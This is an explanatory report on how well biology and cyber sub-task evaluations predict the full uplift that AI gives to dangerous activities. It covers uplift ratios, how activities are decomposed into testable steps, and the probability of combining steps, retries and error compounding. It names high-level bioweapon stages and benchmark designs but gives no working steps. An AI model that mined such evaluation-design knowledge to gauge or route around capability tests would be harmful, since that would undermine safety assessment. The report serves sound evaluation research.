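# How well sub-task evaluations predict the full uplift AI gives to dangerous activities

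## What sub-task evaluations are and what they are used to infer

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could contribute to serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. AI developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test models for such abilities before release. Most of these tests cover only part of a harmful activity, such as answering questions about laboratory technique or exploiting one flaw in one program. A part that evaluators can test and score by itself is called a sub-task, and the whole activity, carried out from start to finish in a single run, is called the end-to-end task.

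### The basic terms

Evaluators usually want to know the uplift, which is how much more likely someone is to succeed, or how much faster they succeed, with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as the performance of people who have the model divided by the performance of people who do not. When performance is a success rate, this ratio is called the risk ratio, and a value of 1 means no uplift.

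Suppose 2 in 100 novices finish a task with internet access alone, and 10 in 100 finish it when they also have a model. The risk ratio is 5 and the difference is 8 percentage points. A rise from 40 to 48 in 100 is also 8 points, but the ratio is only 1.2, so it matters which number a developer reports. If nobody succeeds without the model but some do with it, the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning that the model has made an incapable person capable. In a small study the warning can be wrong, because 20 people with a true success rate of 10% will all fail about one time in eight.

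The success rate without the model is the baseline, and it depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of human uplift studies, which are experiments that compare people with and without access to a model. Some of those studies limited the comparison group to basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or alternative software. An uplift of 2 means something very different when the comparison group had a virologist's help than when it had only a search engine.

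Producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, for example, includes the sub-tasks of growing cells in culture and assembling the right pieces of DNA. A sub-task can also be purely written, such as working out why a virology experiment failed. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of hard troubleshooting questions such as this. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

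In cyber security, for example, an attacker who wants to steal files from a company's network has to get into one machine, gain wider access rights, reach the machine that holds the files and copy them out. Evaluators often test just one of these skills with a capture-the-flag exercise, a deliberately flawed program with a hidden string that the solver can read only by breaking in. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that the UK and US government institutes used Cybench, a collection of such exercises, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

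Both examples involve proxy tasks as well. A proxy task is a safe or legal task that evaluators use in place of a hazardous one because they think it needs the same skills. Volunteers in a laboratory may produce a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, and an AI model may attack a simulated network instead of a real company's. People easily confuse proxies with sub-tasks because most tests are both, but the two can mislead in different ways. A test of a complete attack on a simulated network includes every step, but its result may still mislead if real networks are better defended. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had this worry about a cyber security study, and thought that nobody should care about the measured uplift if the test environment was unrealistic.

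### Why evaluators test parts

The most obvious reason to test sub-tasks is that the whole activity is often illegal or too dangerous to carry out. No ethics board will approve a study that measures how many volunteers can make a pathogen.

Evaluators could instead run the whole activity with a harmless substitute, but this takes a long time. Such a study is possible. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks, although even they tested the stages of the work as separate tasks. According to METR, an AI evaluation organisation with a staff member among the trial's authors, the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work and cost $1.9 million. Developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. Companies typically plan to release a model within days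 or a few weeks of finishing its training, so such a trial cannot finish in time to inform the release decision for the model it tests.

The trial was comparable in price to a question set. METR puts the cost of the VCT at an estimated $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, at $2.9 million. METR regards the shortage of skilled staff as a bigger barrier than cost. Evaluators can also rerun a question set on the next model almost for free, whereas a human study requires them to recruit new people, which Paskov and colleagues report often makes direct comparison across model versions infeasible.

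Developers have arranged their testing accordingly. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing suite of automated evaluations that can keep pace with more frequent model updates, alongside slower studies led by experts. The document Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 describes the processes the company worries about as long, prone to failure and full of bottlenecks. Anthropic tests its models on these processes with question sets, automated tasks on individual steps and exercises with human users. It also reserves the right to skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, so sub-task evaluations may provide most of the evidence about those models.

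### Three inferences from the same scores

Evaluators use sub-task scores to support three conclusions. The first is that the model cannot enable the whole activity, because it fails at something necessary. The second is that the model can enable it, because it succeeds at the parts. The third is an estimate of how much uplift the model gives, based on how high the scores are. Discussions of a model's risk often shift between these conclusions, although evidence that supports one may provide almost no support for the others.

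Ruling a capability out takes the least evidence, because a single failure can be enough. If a person cannot complete or get around a necessary step, success at the other steps is irrelevant. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests, gives an example of this reasoning. An imaginary developer sets a threshold of 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, based on the score of a novice with an undergraduate science background. Answering such questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks the capability, but a score above 60% is only minor evidence that the model has it.

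The inference still requires the low score to reflect what the model can do. Models sometimes refuse hazardous questions that they could answer, so Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards. The step also has to be necessary on every route to the goal. Paskov and colleagues quote a researcher who warns that to study anything at all, researchers have to pick one pathway, and that finding no uplift there does not rule out uplift on the others. Other software can also open new routes. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that AI agents combined with specialised biological tools may have capabilities that are not apparent when evaluators look at either alone.

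The person must also need help with the step in question. A model that is useless for growing cells can still give a lot of uplift to someone who already knows how to grow them but is stuck on the DNA.

Biology question sets can mostly no longer provide this kind of reassurance. Companies used to point out that their models did worse than experts, but METR observes that models now do better than experts on most of these benchmarks. Harder tests can still be used to rule out a capability. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon, largely because people who worked with it found its original ideas weak and its strategic judgement poor. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed with the conclusion but objected that it might rest on fewer than ten experts, and asked for new automated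 tests of the bottlenecks or of proxies for them.

Ruling a capability in takes much more evidence. The evidence has to cover every necessary step, including the ones nobody thought to test, and show that the steps work together. A scoring method from AISI shows this problem on a small scale. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink ask a model for complete written instructions for a laboratory project and grade the answer in two ways. Partial credits add up everything the plan gets right. The end-to-end score, from 0 to 10, stops rising at the first level whose requirements the plan does not meet, and any plan below 5 lacks something fundamental and would fail if followed as written. A plan can therefore earn a good share of the partial credits but score 2 out of 10 and be useless to anyone who cannot spot the gap. Even a high end-to-end score measures only the quality of a written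 plan. Pencharz and colleagues note that writing a plan involves no trial and error, and they are unsure whether their scores predict how much a model would help in a laboratory.

Developers have run into the same difficulty with real decisions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the model was clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the scores did not establish whether it could enable the whole activity. As a reasonable precaution, Anthropic applied stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them.

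A model's score alone is not enough to measure uplift, because uplift also depends on the baseline, which is how well people do without the model. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of troubleshooting questions correctly. It adds little if novices with a search engine can answer 75%, but a great deal if they can answer only 10%. Even then, the gain is in answering troubleshooting questions, and evaluators still have to find out how much those questions matter to the whole activity.

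Uplift may also differ between parts of an activity. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison between groups with and without a model, with experts rating the results. In the chemical domain, the ratings showed no uplift in scientific accuracy, but uplift in the practical side of carrying out a plan came close to the study's threshold for concern when the task was to improve an existing plan. An average of the two results would not accurately describe either, and any other weighting requires a judgement about which part holds people back.

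To get around this, Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past uplift studies to fit a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, then using it to forecast the uplift of new models. The idea is sensible but has very little data behind it so far. They say existing studies suffer from small samples, missing comparison groups and inconsistent methods. They also suggest a modest standard for a proxy task, which would need to explain more than 25% of the variance in performance on similar tasks. A proxy like that might help to rank models by risk, but it would be a poor basis for telling a twofold uplift from a fivefold one.

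### Who or what earns the score

A sub-task evaluation can test a model that answers questions, a model that acts, or a person who uses a model. The VCT usually tests a model answering alone. Capture-the-flag exercises test AI agents, which are systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision, typically by running programs and using other tools over many steps. In its classification of biology tests, the Frontier Model Forum likewise separates the knowledge a step requires from the ability to carry out that step independently.

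The score that best reflects the danger depends on the threat. METR (2024) published a test protocol for AI systems that could accomplish harmful tasks end-to-end without human help. For that threat, the best measure is the agent's own success rate on the complete task. If someone wants to make a virus at a laboratory bench, the model can only advise, and a person has to do the work. The model's own score doesn't set a lower or upper limit on how well that person will do, because they may misapply a correct answer or catch a wrong one.

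Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that uplift studies measure people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Without the model-alone condition, researchers cannot tell whether the participants contributed anything or merely passed along the model's work.

Expert ratings of "uplift" are opinions about how much a model would help, given by people who already know the field. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, specialists worked with the model and then rated its uplift on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Nobody in such an exercise attempts the task without the model, so researchers cannot compare success rates with and without it. The ratings are therefore not measurements of uplift, though they are easy to misread that way.

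The easiest scores to collect come from models working alone on parts of an activity, but in biology the danger is what a person could complete with a model's help. When do scores on the parts predict the result for the whole activity?

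## How a hazardous activity is divided into testable sub-tasks

Sub-task scores can predict the result for a whole activity only if the sub-tasks together make up that activity. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tests for AI agents, recommends choosing tasks that match steps on a route to harm, so that evaluators can combine the scores to estimate whether a model could complete the route. No hazardous activity has an official list of steps, so someone has to write one.

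### From a scenario to a set of tests

Evaluators begin with a scenario, because a government programme and a lone amateur would go about making a weapon differently. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) builds each scenario from three choices: who attacks, what they attack and by what means. The choice of attacker greatly affects the test. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* that a state already employs trained scientists and would ask a model about advanced techniques, while a small extremist cell would ask basic questions about how to obtain or produce anything at all. A model that is worthless to the state could therefore still be very useful to the cell.

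Evaluators next list the steps, usually by asking experts, who reason from past cases and their knowledge of the field. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody who worked on their framework had planned or carried out a biological attack, and they admit that a real attacker might find a route none of them thought of.

Evaluators then decide which steps are necessary. Ackerman and colleagues had their experts mark each task as essential or preferred, and note whether it applied to all agents, aims and routes or only some. These labels show which of a model's failures could help rule out a capability.

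Next, evaluators substitute proxy tasks for steps that are too dangerous to test. At AISI, Pencharz and colleagues asked models for plans to make petunias resistant to a pesticide, or to produce large quantities of an antifungal bacterium. They wanted multi-step tasks that are hard for non-experts and require tacit knowledge, the practical skills that people learn by doing or watching and find hard to write down.

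Finally, each test needs a pass mark, and evaluators have little evidence for choosing one. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), experts graded participants' written answers to research tasks out of 10. In principle only a 10 meant the answer would work, but OpenAI treated 8 as the level for concern, partly because very few people scored 9 or 10 on most tasks. Pencharz and colleagues set the mark for a workable plan at 5 out of 10, based on the views of a small group of experts.

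Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, used two pass marks, 6 for cautious users of the test and 8 for more tolerant ones. One model gave answers complete enough to cause concern 42.3% of the time with the mark at 6 and 13.0% of the time with the mark at 8.

### Four schemes in use

OpenAI's 2024 study used the simplest scheme. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, split the making of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and wrote one research task for each. Each task required a written answer, which took participants 20 to 30 minutes on average. The scheme covers the whole process, but it represents each stage with a single task. It also leaves out all physical work, which OpenAI acknowledged might be a sizeable obstacle,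 especially for people with student-level experience.

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework divides the activity much more finely, down to single questions. Ackerman and colleagues, from the research firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, drafted an outline of how someone would develop and use a bacterial weapon, and ten biosecurity experts revised it. The revised outline has 9 categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask while working on those tasks. The researchers cut these to 1,361 by merging duplicates and removing questions that were unclear, too general or easy to answer without AI.

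This scheme includes work that biology tests normally omit, such as choosing a target and avoiding detection. Ackerman and colleagues say that models sometimes helped a lot with such work in earlier experiments, which they can't describe for security reasons. However, they asked their experts to leave out tasks common to many types of terrorist attack. This stops the same general skill from being counted several times, but an attacker would still have to do those tasks, and a model might help with them. The outline lists gaining expertise with a note that it needs no tasks, so the scheme never tests it. The pilot covers only bacteria, and only models without specialised biological tools.

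*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) criticises the framework for focusing on separate tasks, with no model of how misuse develops from beginning to end and no explicit scale for how serious it has become. The criticism is only partly fair. Every question belongs to a task, an element and a category, so evaluators can see which part of the activity a dangerous answer relates to, but not whether the answers would work together.

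In cyber security, evaluators can use ATT&CK, an existing public catalogue of what attackers do in real intrusions, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue is organised by tactic, meaning an attacker's goal, such as initial access to a network. Under each tactic, it lists techniques, which are specific ways of achieving that goal. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used the 14 tactics to break down nine attack scenarios, which they had refined with four cyber security experts.

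A catalogue of past attacks such as ATT&CK has firmer support than a list of steps that experts work out for a kind of attack that has rarely happened. It will still miss methods that nobody has observed yet, including any that become practical only with AI. It also doesn't cover how many people will attack, how often they will try or how much damage they will do, so Murray and colleagues estimated these separately. ATT&CK doesn't include tests either, so they used estimates from experts and language models to convert models' scores on two existing sets of hacking exercises into the chance of success at each tactic.

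In its long-form tasks, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for a complete written plan and divides the activity only in the marking guide, where subject experts list what a plan must contain to reach each score. A language model grades each plan ten times, and AISI takes the median. When human experts checked a sample of the petunia plans that the automatic grader had rated feasible, they downgraded more than 70% of them. A common reason was that the grader had passed plans that didn't name the particular piece of carrier DNA they would use, which the marking guide required. Pencharz and colleagues were unsure whether naming it mattered to success. They also had no scores from human experts for comparison. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later supplied such scores for tasks of this type.

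### Five ways a division goes wrong

The most obvious mistake in dividing up an activity is leaving out a step. Tests rarely cover obtaining materials or setting up a place to work, although a person starting from nothing has to do both. Tests also omit some steps because nobody can score them. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems on designing mutations, kept a candidate task only if databases of laboratory measurements held good data to mark the answers against. That rule is sensible for marking, but it means the available data partly determine which dangers get tested. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes its three tasks as only "a slice of the risk pathway" to a biological attack.

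Leaving a sub-task out of a test does not always matter. The test can skip setting up a laboratory if the scenario concerns a trained worker who already has one. But if the scenario concerns an amateur without a laboratory, a model could score 100% on every tested step and the amateur could still have no chance of success. Omissions can also hide uplift, when a model helps with the sub-tasks that were left out.

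Evaluators can also test every step without testing whether the output of one step works as the input to the next, as a real attack requires. Suppose an AI agent has to steal a password in one cyber test, and in another it is given a working password and has to move through the network. The agent could pass both even if the passwords it steals would never open the accounts it needs in the second test. The steps of a biological attack also depend on each other. Ackerman and colleagues note that the choice of biological agent can affect the choice of target, and that different production methods call for different ways of avoiding detection.

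OpenAI deliberately gave each of its five tasks a different process and biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into instructions for one weapon. Within a task, a participant who missed a preliminary step got no accuracy points for the more advanced steps in that part of the answer. The graders could not apply this rule across tasks, so the study could measure whether people found good information about each stage, but not whether anyone could produce a consistent plan for all five.

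Third, the test reveals part of the plan. An evaluator who asks how to check the quality of a product has already told the test-taker that it needs checking, and at what point, which a real novice might never think of. Ackerman and colleagues asked non-experts to write questions so that the test would reflect how an inexperienced attacker thinks, but the non-experts worked from tasks that experts had listed, often with hints about what each task involved. The same researchers withheld the ordered list of 117 tasks from the public because it could serve as a step-by-step blueprint for an attack. If the list would help an attacker that much, working it out is a substantial part of the activity, and tests that present the tasks one by one leave that part out. AISI's long-form tasks avoid this by stating only the goal.

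Alternative routes cause errors in the opposite direction, because they make a model look less dangerous than it is. The Biothreat outline lists seven ways to have a starting sample, including already possessing it. Ackerman and colleagues call their outline a schema rather than a chain because the experts' comments showed that the process had many routes and feedback loops. Every route requires a sample, but "obtain a sample" is too broad to test, and each narrower task that evaluators could test can be avoided by taking another route. Marking has the same problem, because the grader wrongly gives a low score to a plan that uses a valid method missing from AISI's marking guide.

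Proxy tasks can be easier or harder than the steps they replace. LAB-Bench includes questions that test whether AI systems can find errors deliberately added to published laboratory protocols. An attacker could look up the correct protocol, so a model's failure to find the error might not hold them back. Other proxy tasks replace a dangerous organism with a harmless one. Less public information exists about laboratory work with tightly controlled pathogens than with common laboratory bacteria, but there is a lot of historical writing about some of these pathogens as weapons. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues argue that a model could therefore perform worse or better with the real organism than with the substitute. They named real pathogens in their tests and reduced the danger by not supplying reference answers.

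### Epoch AI's assessment of developers' tests

In June 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI examined whether eight AI developers' biological tests measured the risk that amateurs would make a weapon. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they had run such tests. Ho and Berg found high scores on the public question sets very hard to interpret, because the questions leave out many of the complications of real work.

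Ho and Berg could say less about the other tests, because developers had described them only briefly. In its trial of Claude Opus 4, for instance, Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%. That makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores or explained where the threshold came from. Some secrecy protects dangerous information, but Ho and Berg doubted that it could justify leaving out details like the range of a score.

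An important criticism of sub-task evaluations is that they omit steps. People who doubt that language models make biological attacks much more likely usually point to the need for hands-on skill, which comes only with practice, and for a well-equipped laboratory. Written tests measure neither properly, so a model could do well on every one of them and sceptics would still have little reason to change their minds.

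Ho and Berg were not sure the sceptics were right, however. They noted that expert virologists do not seem to rank hands-on skill far above other obstacles, and that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. But because the tests could not rule out the danger either, they thought Anthropic was largely justified in protecting Claude Opus 4 more strictly.

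The conclusion seems right, but their reply about laboratory access works only for attackers who have a laboratory. Many people do, which is a good reason to worry about them, but it does not make the tests more informative about an amateur without one. Developers would have to say which attacker they have in mind before anyone could judge whether the omission matters. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already called for more precise accounts of how AI models would lead to physical harm, and for more realistic tests.

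*AI and biological risk*, a later forecasting post, agreed with Epoch AI that Anthropic's results were confusing and cited its view that the VCT was much more informative than the other common question sets. Epoch AI's Ho and Berg suggested running laboratory trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, rather than for each new model. They warned that even these trials could overestimate uplift if the proxy task was too simple or if the organisers provided a laboratory that an attacker would have to build. The trials could also underestimate uplift, because volunteers have less time and determination than someone intent on an attack.

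### How finely to divide

Even when a division avoids all these errors, the size of the sub-tasks can change the headline score. Suppose an activity has three steps, and a model always succeeds at the first but succeeds only 20% of the time at each of the other two. Its average score is about 47%. If evaluators split the first step into four smaller ones, the model succeeds at all four and its average over the six steps rises to about 73%, though it is no closer to completing the activity.

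In real schemes too, the weight each category gets depends on how the scores are averaged. The Biothreat framework has 24 tasks and 279 questions on acquisition, but only 5 tasks and 30 questions on attack enhancement. The two categories count equally in an average over categories, but acquisition counts almost five times as much in an average over tasks and more than nine times as much in an average over questions. These ratios reflect how many tasks the experts listed and how many questions remained after editing, rather than anyone's judgement of how much each category matters.

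Ackerman and colleagues built their hierarchy partly because long, unstructured lists of questions can mislead. If 10 or 20 questions all depend on one underlying ability, a single improvement in the model looks like 10 or 20 improvements. An average score can also hide a danger, because a model that fails 75% of the questions might still get right the 25% that together give fairly complete instructions for one weapons-related task.

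Rules for identifying important steps also depend on how large the steps are. Murray and colleagues describe how Rodriguez and colleagues analyzed cyber attacks, counting a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the resources needed for the whole attack. Under that rule, a step that takes 12% is a bottleneck, but if someone describes it as two steps of 6% each, neither is.

Dividing an activity into smaller sub-tasks can reveal abilities that an end-to-end test misses. AISI's end-to-end score stops at the first failure, so after an early mistake it doesn't measure how well the model would have handled the later steps. Pencharz and colleagues suggest grading each step separately to find out where models get stuck. But each extra division adds a transition between steps that the tests may not check, and gives the model a little more of the plan.

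Splitting a step on paper does not change anyone's chance of completing the whole activity, so a sound method of combining the scores, unlike a simple average, should give the same result before and after the split.

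## How sub-task success rates combine into success at the whole task

To complete an activity, a person has to succeed at the first necessary step, then at the second, and so on to the last. The chance of doing all of this follows from a basic law of probability, the chain rule. For three steps it is:

P(all) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2)

"P(2 given 1)" means the success rate at step 2 among people who succeeded at step 1. The chain rule holds however finely evaluators divide the activity. For example, splitting a step that always succeeds into four steps that always succeed only adds factors of 1 to the product.

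Separate tests measure P(1), P(2) and P(3) among everyone who took each test, not these conditional rates. Multiplying the measured rates gives the correct success rate for the whole task if success at one step does not change the chance of success at another. This condition is called the independence assumption.

Multiplying the success rates of separately tested steps can underestimate or overestimate success at the whole task. Everyone takes the test of step 2, but in a real attempt only people who got through step 1 reach it, and they tend to be more capable than average, so the product is too low. Evaluators also usually give test-takers correct materials for step 2, whereas in a real attempt people have to use whatever they made in step 1. This difference makes the product too high.

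### Bounds that hold without independence

Even if the steps are not independent, their separate success rates limit P(all), the probability of completing every step. P(all) cannot be higher than the smallest rate, because completing the activity requires completing its hardest step. The chance of failing at least one step is at most the sum of the chances of failing each step, so with n steps, P(all) is at least the sum of the success rates minus (n − 1), or 0 if that number is negative.

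| Success rates | Lower bound | Product | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps at 90% | 70% | 73% | 90% |
| Three steps at 50% | 0% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Three steps at 18% | 0% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Ten steps at 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |

The bounds are useful when all the scores are very high, or when one is so low that it nearly rules out success. Between those extremes, they leave a wide range. With three steps at 18% each, the chance of completing the whole task could be anywhere from 0 to about 30 times the product of the three scores.

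The bounds also hold only if the sub-task rates describe the same people working under the conditions of a real attempt. If a test allows one try at a step, an attacker who can try ten times may succeed more often than the upper bound implies. Success may also fall below the lower bound if the test supplied good materials and the attacker has to use poor ones.

### When some people are better at everything

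Suppose 10% of people are skilled and succeed at each of three steps with probability 0.9, while the other 90% succeed at each step with probability 0.1. For any one person, the steps are independent. The average success rate at each step is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, and multiplying the three averages gives 0.6%. But a skilled person completes all three steps with probability 0.729 and an unskilled person with probability 0.001, so the true rate for the group is 0.1 × 0.729 + 0.9 × 0.001, or 7.4%, about 13 times the product of the averages.

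The chain rule gets this right because it uses each step's success rate among the people who passed the earlier steps. Out of 1,000 people, 180 pass step 1, and half of those are skilled. Of the 180, 90 pass step 2, and 81 of those are skilled. About 74 of the 90 then pass step 3. The success rate rises from 18% to 50% to 82% because most of the unskilled people fail the early steps, while each person's ability stays the same.

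The error grows with the number of steps. With six steps instead of three, the true rate is 5.3% and the product is 0.003%, which is too low by a factor of more than 1,500.

This error doesn't cancel out of the risk ratio, even though the product is too low both with and without the model. The table starts from the same group and shows three ways a model might help.

| What the model changes | New average per step | Risk ratio from the products | True risk ratio |
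|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled people succeed at each step with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 27% | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| The skilled share of the group rises from 10% to 20% | 26% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Skilled people always succeed | 19% | 1.2 | 1.4 |

In the top row, the model doubles the success rate of most of the group at every step, but hardly any more people finish the whole task, because a person who succeeds 20% of the time almost never succeeds three times in a row. Multiplying the average sub-task success rates underestimates how many people succeed and greatly overestimates the uplift. In the bottom row, the model barely raises sub-task scores, yet the uplift is larger than in the top row. Evaluators therefore need to know who a model helps as well as how much it raises the average.

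Mixed ability can also make the product of average success rates too high, if people are good at different things. Suppose half of a group succeeds at computer work 90% of the time and at laboratory work 10% of the time, and the other half is the reverse. The average success rate is 50% at each step, so the product is 25%, but each individual has only a 9% chance of doing both. Two people with opposite strengths who work together have an 81% chance. A model that provides the skill a person lacks could therefore give either of them a lot of uplift.

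### When early errors spoil later steps

People can pass the test for one step and still produce something that makes the next step harder. Suppose 80% of people pass each of two separate tests, and evaluators supply good material for the step 2 test. In a real attempt, half of the people who pass step 1 make material that is only just good enough, which lowers their chance at step 2 from 80% to 40%. P(2 given 1) is then 60%, and P(all) is 48%. Multiplying the two test pass rates would give 64%, and even the lower bound from the separate tests would be 60%.

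*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes AI agents that make a small mistake early in ordinary office or programming work, such as leaving out a filter or using the wrong ID, and then reuse the result as if it were correct. Their final output can be internally consistent but wrong, which makes the original mistake hard to find.

Errors can also make a model less accurate at later steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list that paired common words with numbers. Each turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would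 have been 86% after 15 turns.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the conversation so that more or fewer of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors there were, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models had the same weakness, but versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before they answer did not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

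This kind of deterioration may therefore matter less for newer models, although adding numbers is much simpler than a real project. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

Sinha and colleagues also used this product to calculate how many steps a model can complete with probability s. If every step succeeds with the same probability p and errors can't be corrected, the number is ln(s) ÷ ln(p). A model therefore has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. A 100-question test can hardly distinguish those two models, so a model's sub-task scores could look flat while the length of the tasks it can complete grows tenfold.

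### Retries

The calculations so far assume one attempt at each step. A step with a 20% success rate is much less of an obstacle to someone who can keep trying, because the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The chance of completing three such steps in a row is 0.8% with one try at each step and 71% with ten.

Retrying a step only helps if the person notices that it failed. If they notice half of their failures and otherwise carry on with a bad result, their chance of getting through the step never exceeds about 33%, however many tries they have. Some failures only show up at the end, and then the person may have to start over. Ten tries at the whole three-step sequence give a 7.7% chance of at least one success.

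People who fail a step must also be able to try again. With enough material for three tries, their chance of completing the step with a 20% success rate rises to 49%. A failed attempt to break into a network can alert its owners, which may make the next attempt harder or impossible.

Finally, the tries have to be independent. If the 20% score means that one person in five can always do the step and the others never can, ten tries are no better than one. AI agents seem to be partly like this. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's records of agents that attempted the same software tasks several times. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), the pair found that an agent's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Evaluators with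 data on repeated attempts should use the success rate they observed over ten tries instead of calculating it from the rate for one.

Agents also miss many of their own mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) used another AI model to find errors in long runs by Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on two sets of tasks. Errors appeared in 79% of runs on one set and 96% on the other. Qwen3-8B later recovered from about 19% of its faulty steps, and corrected all its errors in about 14% of the runs that had any. Larger models probably do better. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, reports that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions, but still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback. An agent can tell whether an exploit worked, but it may get no feedback on a slightly wrong laboratory plan for days.

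### Testing the prediction on small composite tasks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) directly compared performance on a larger task with performance predicted from its sub-tasks in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10%.

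One of the four tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and its sub-task was to estimate the height of a single block. In the second task, the model already knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. In the third, it also had to build those towers while some of its actions went wrong at random. In the fourth, it had to do all of this and measure the blocks as well. Everitt and colleagues ran each model 30 times on every task and sub-task for each number of blocks.

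They then simulated how well a model would do if it performed each sub-task as well as it had in isolation. For the two-block tower, a simulation took the true heights, added errors drawn from the model's own results on the measuring sub-task, and picked the two blocks that now seemed tallest. Everitt and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each task and setting. This is a better method than multiplying pass rates, because a slightly wrong measurement can carry over into a slightly worse tower. They scored each model as follows:

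(actual result − result of random choices) ÷ (predicted result − result of random choices)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its sub-task results predicted, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Most models scored below 1 on some tasks, especially those that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the prediction, and their shortfall was within the margin of error.

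Much of the shortfall came from careless measuring. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor tower. The length of the conversation did not explain most of the drop. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same sub-tasks one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they did the whole task on their own.

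Predictions from sub-task results were not always too high. At planning and building two equal towers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as predicted, though not perfectly. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a tower to specification and no better than the other models at the whole task.

Everitt and colleagues interpret the gap as a lack of "goal-directedness", meaning that models do not fully use the abilities they have. If so, better elicitation (getting a model to perform at its best) should narrow the gap. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the predicted level.

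The models in this experiment are now old, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often invented the simulator's replies, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models. Everitt and colleagues also excluded runs that took too long, which may have hidden some failures. Still, the experiment shows that sub-task tests can overestimate a model even when it understands the plan and has the skill for every step.

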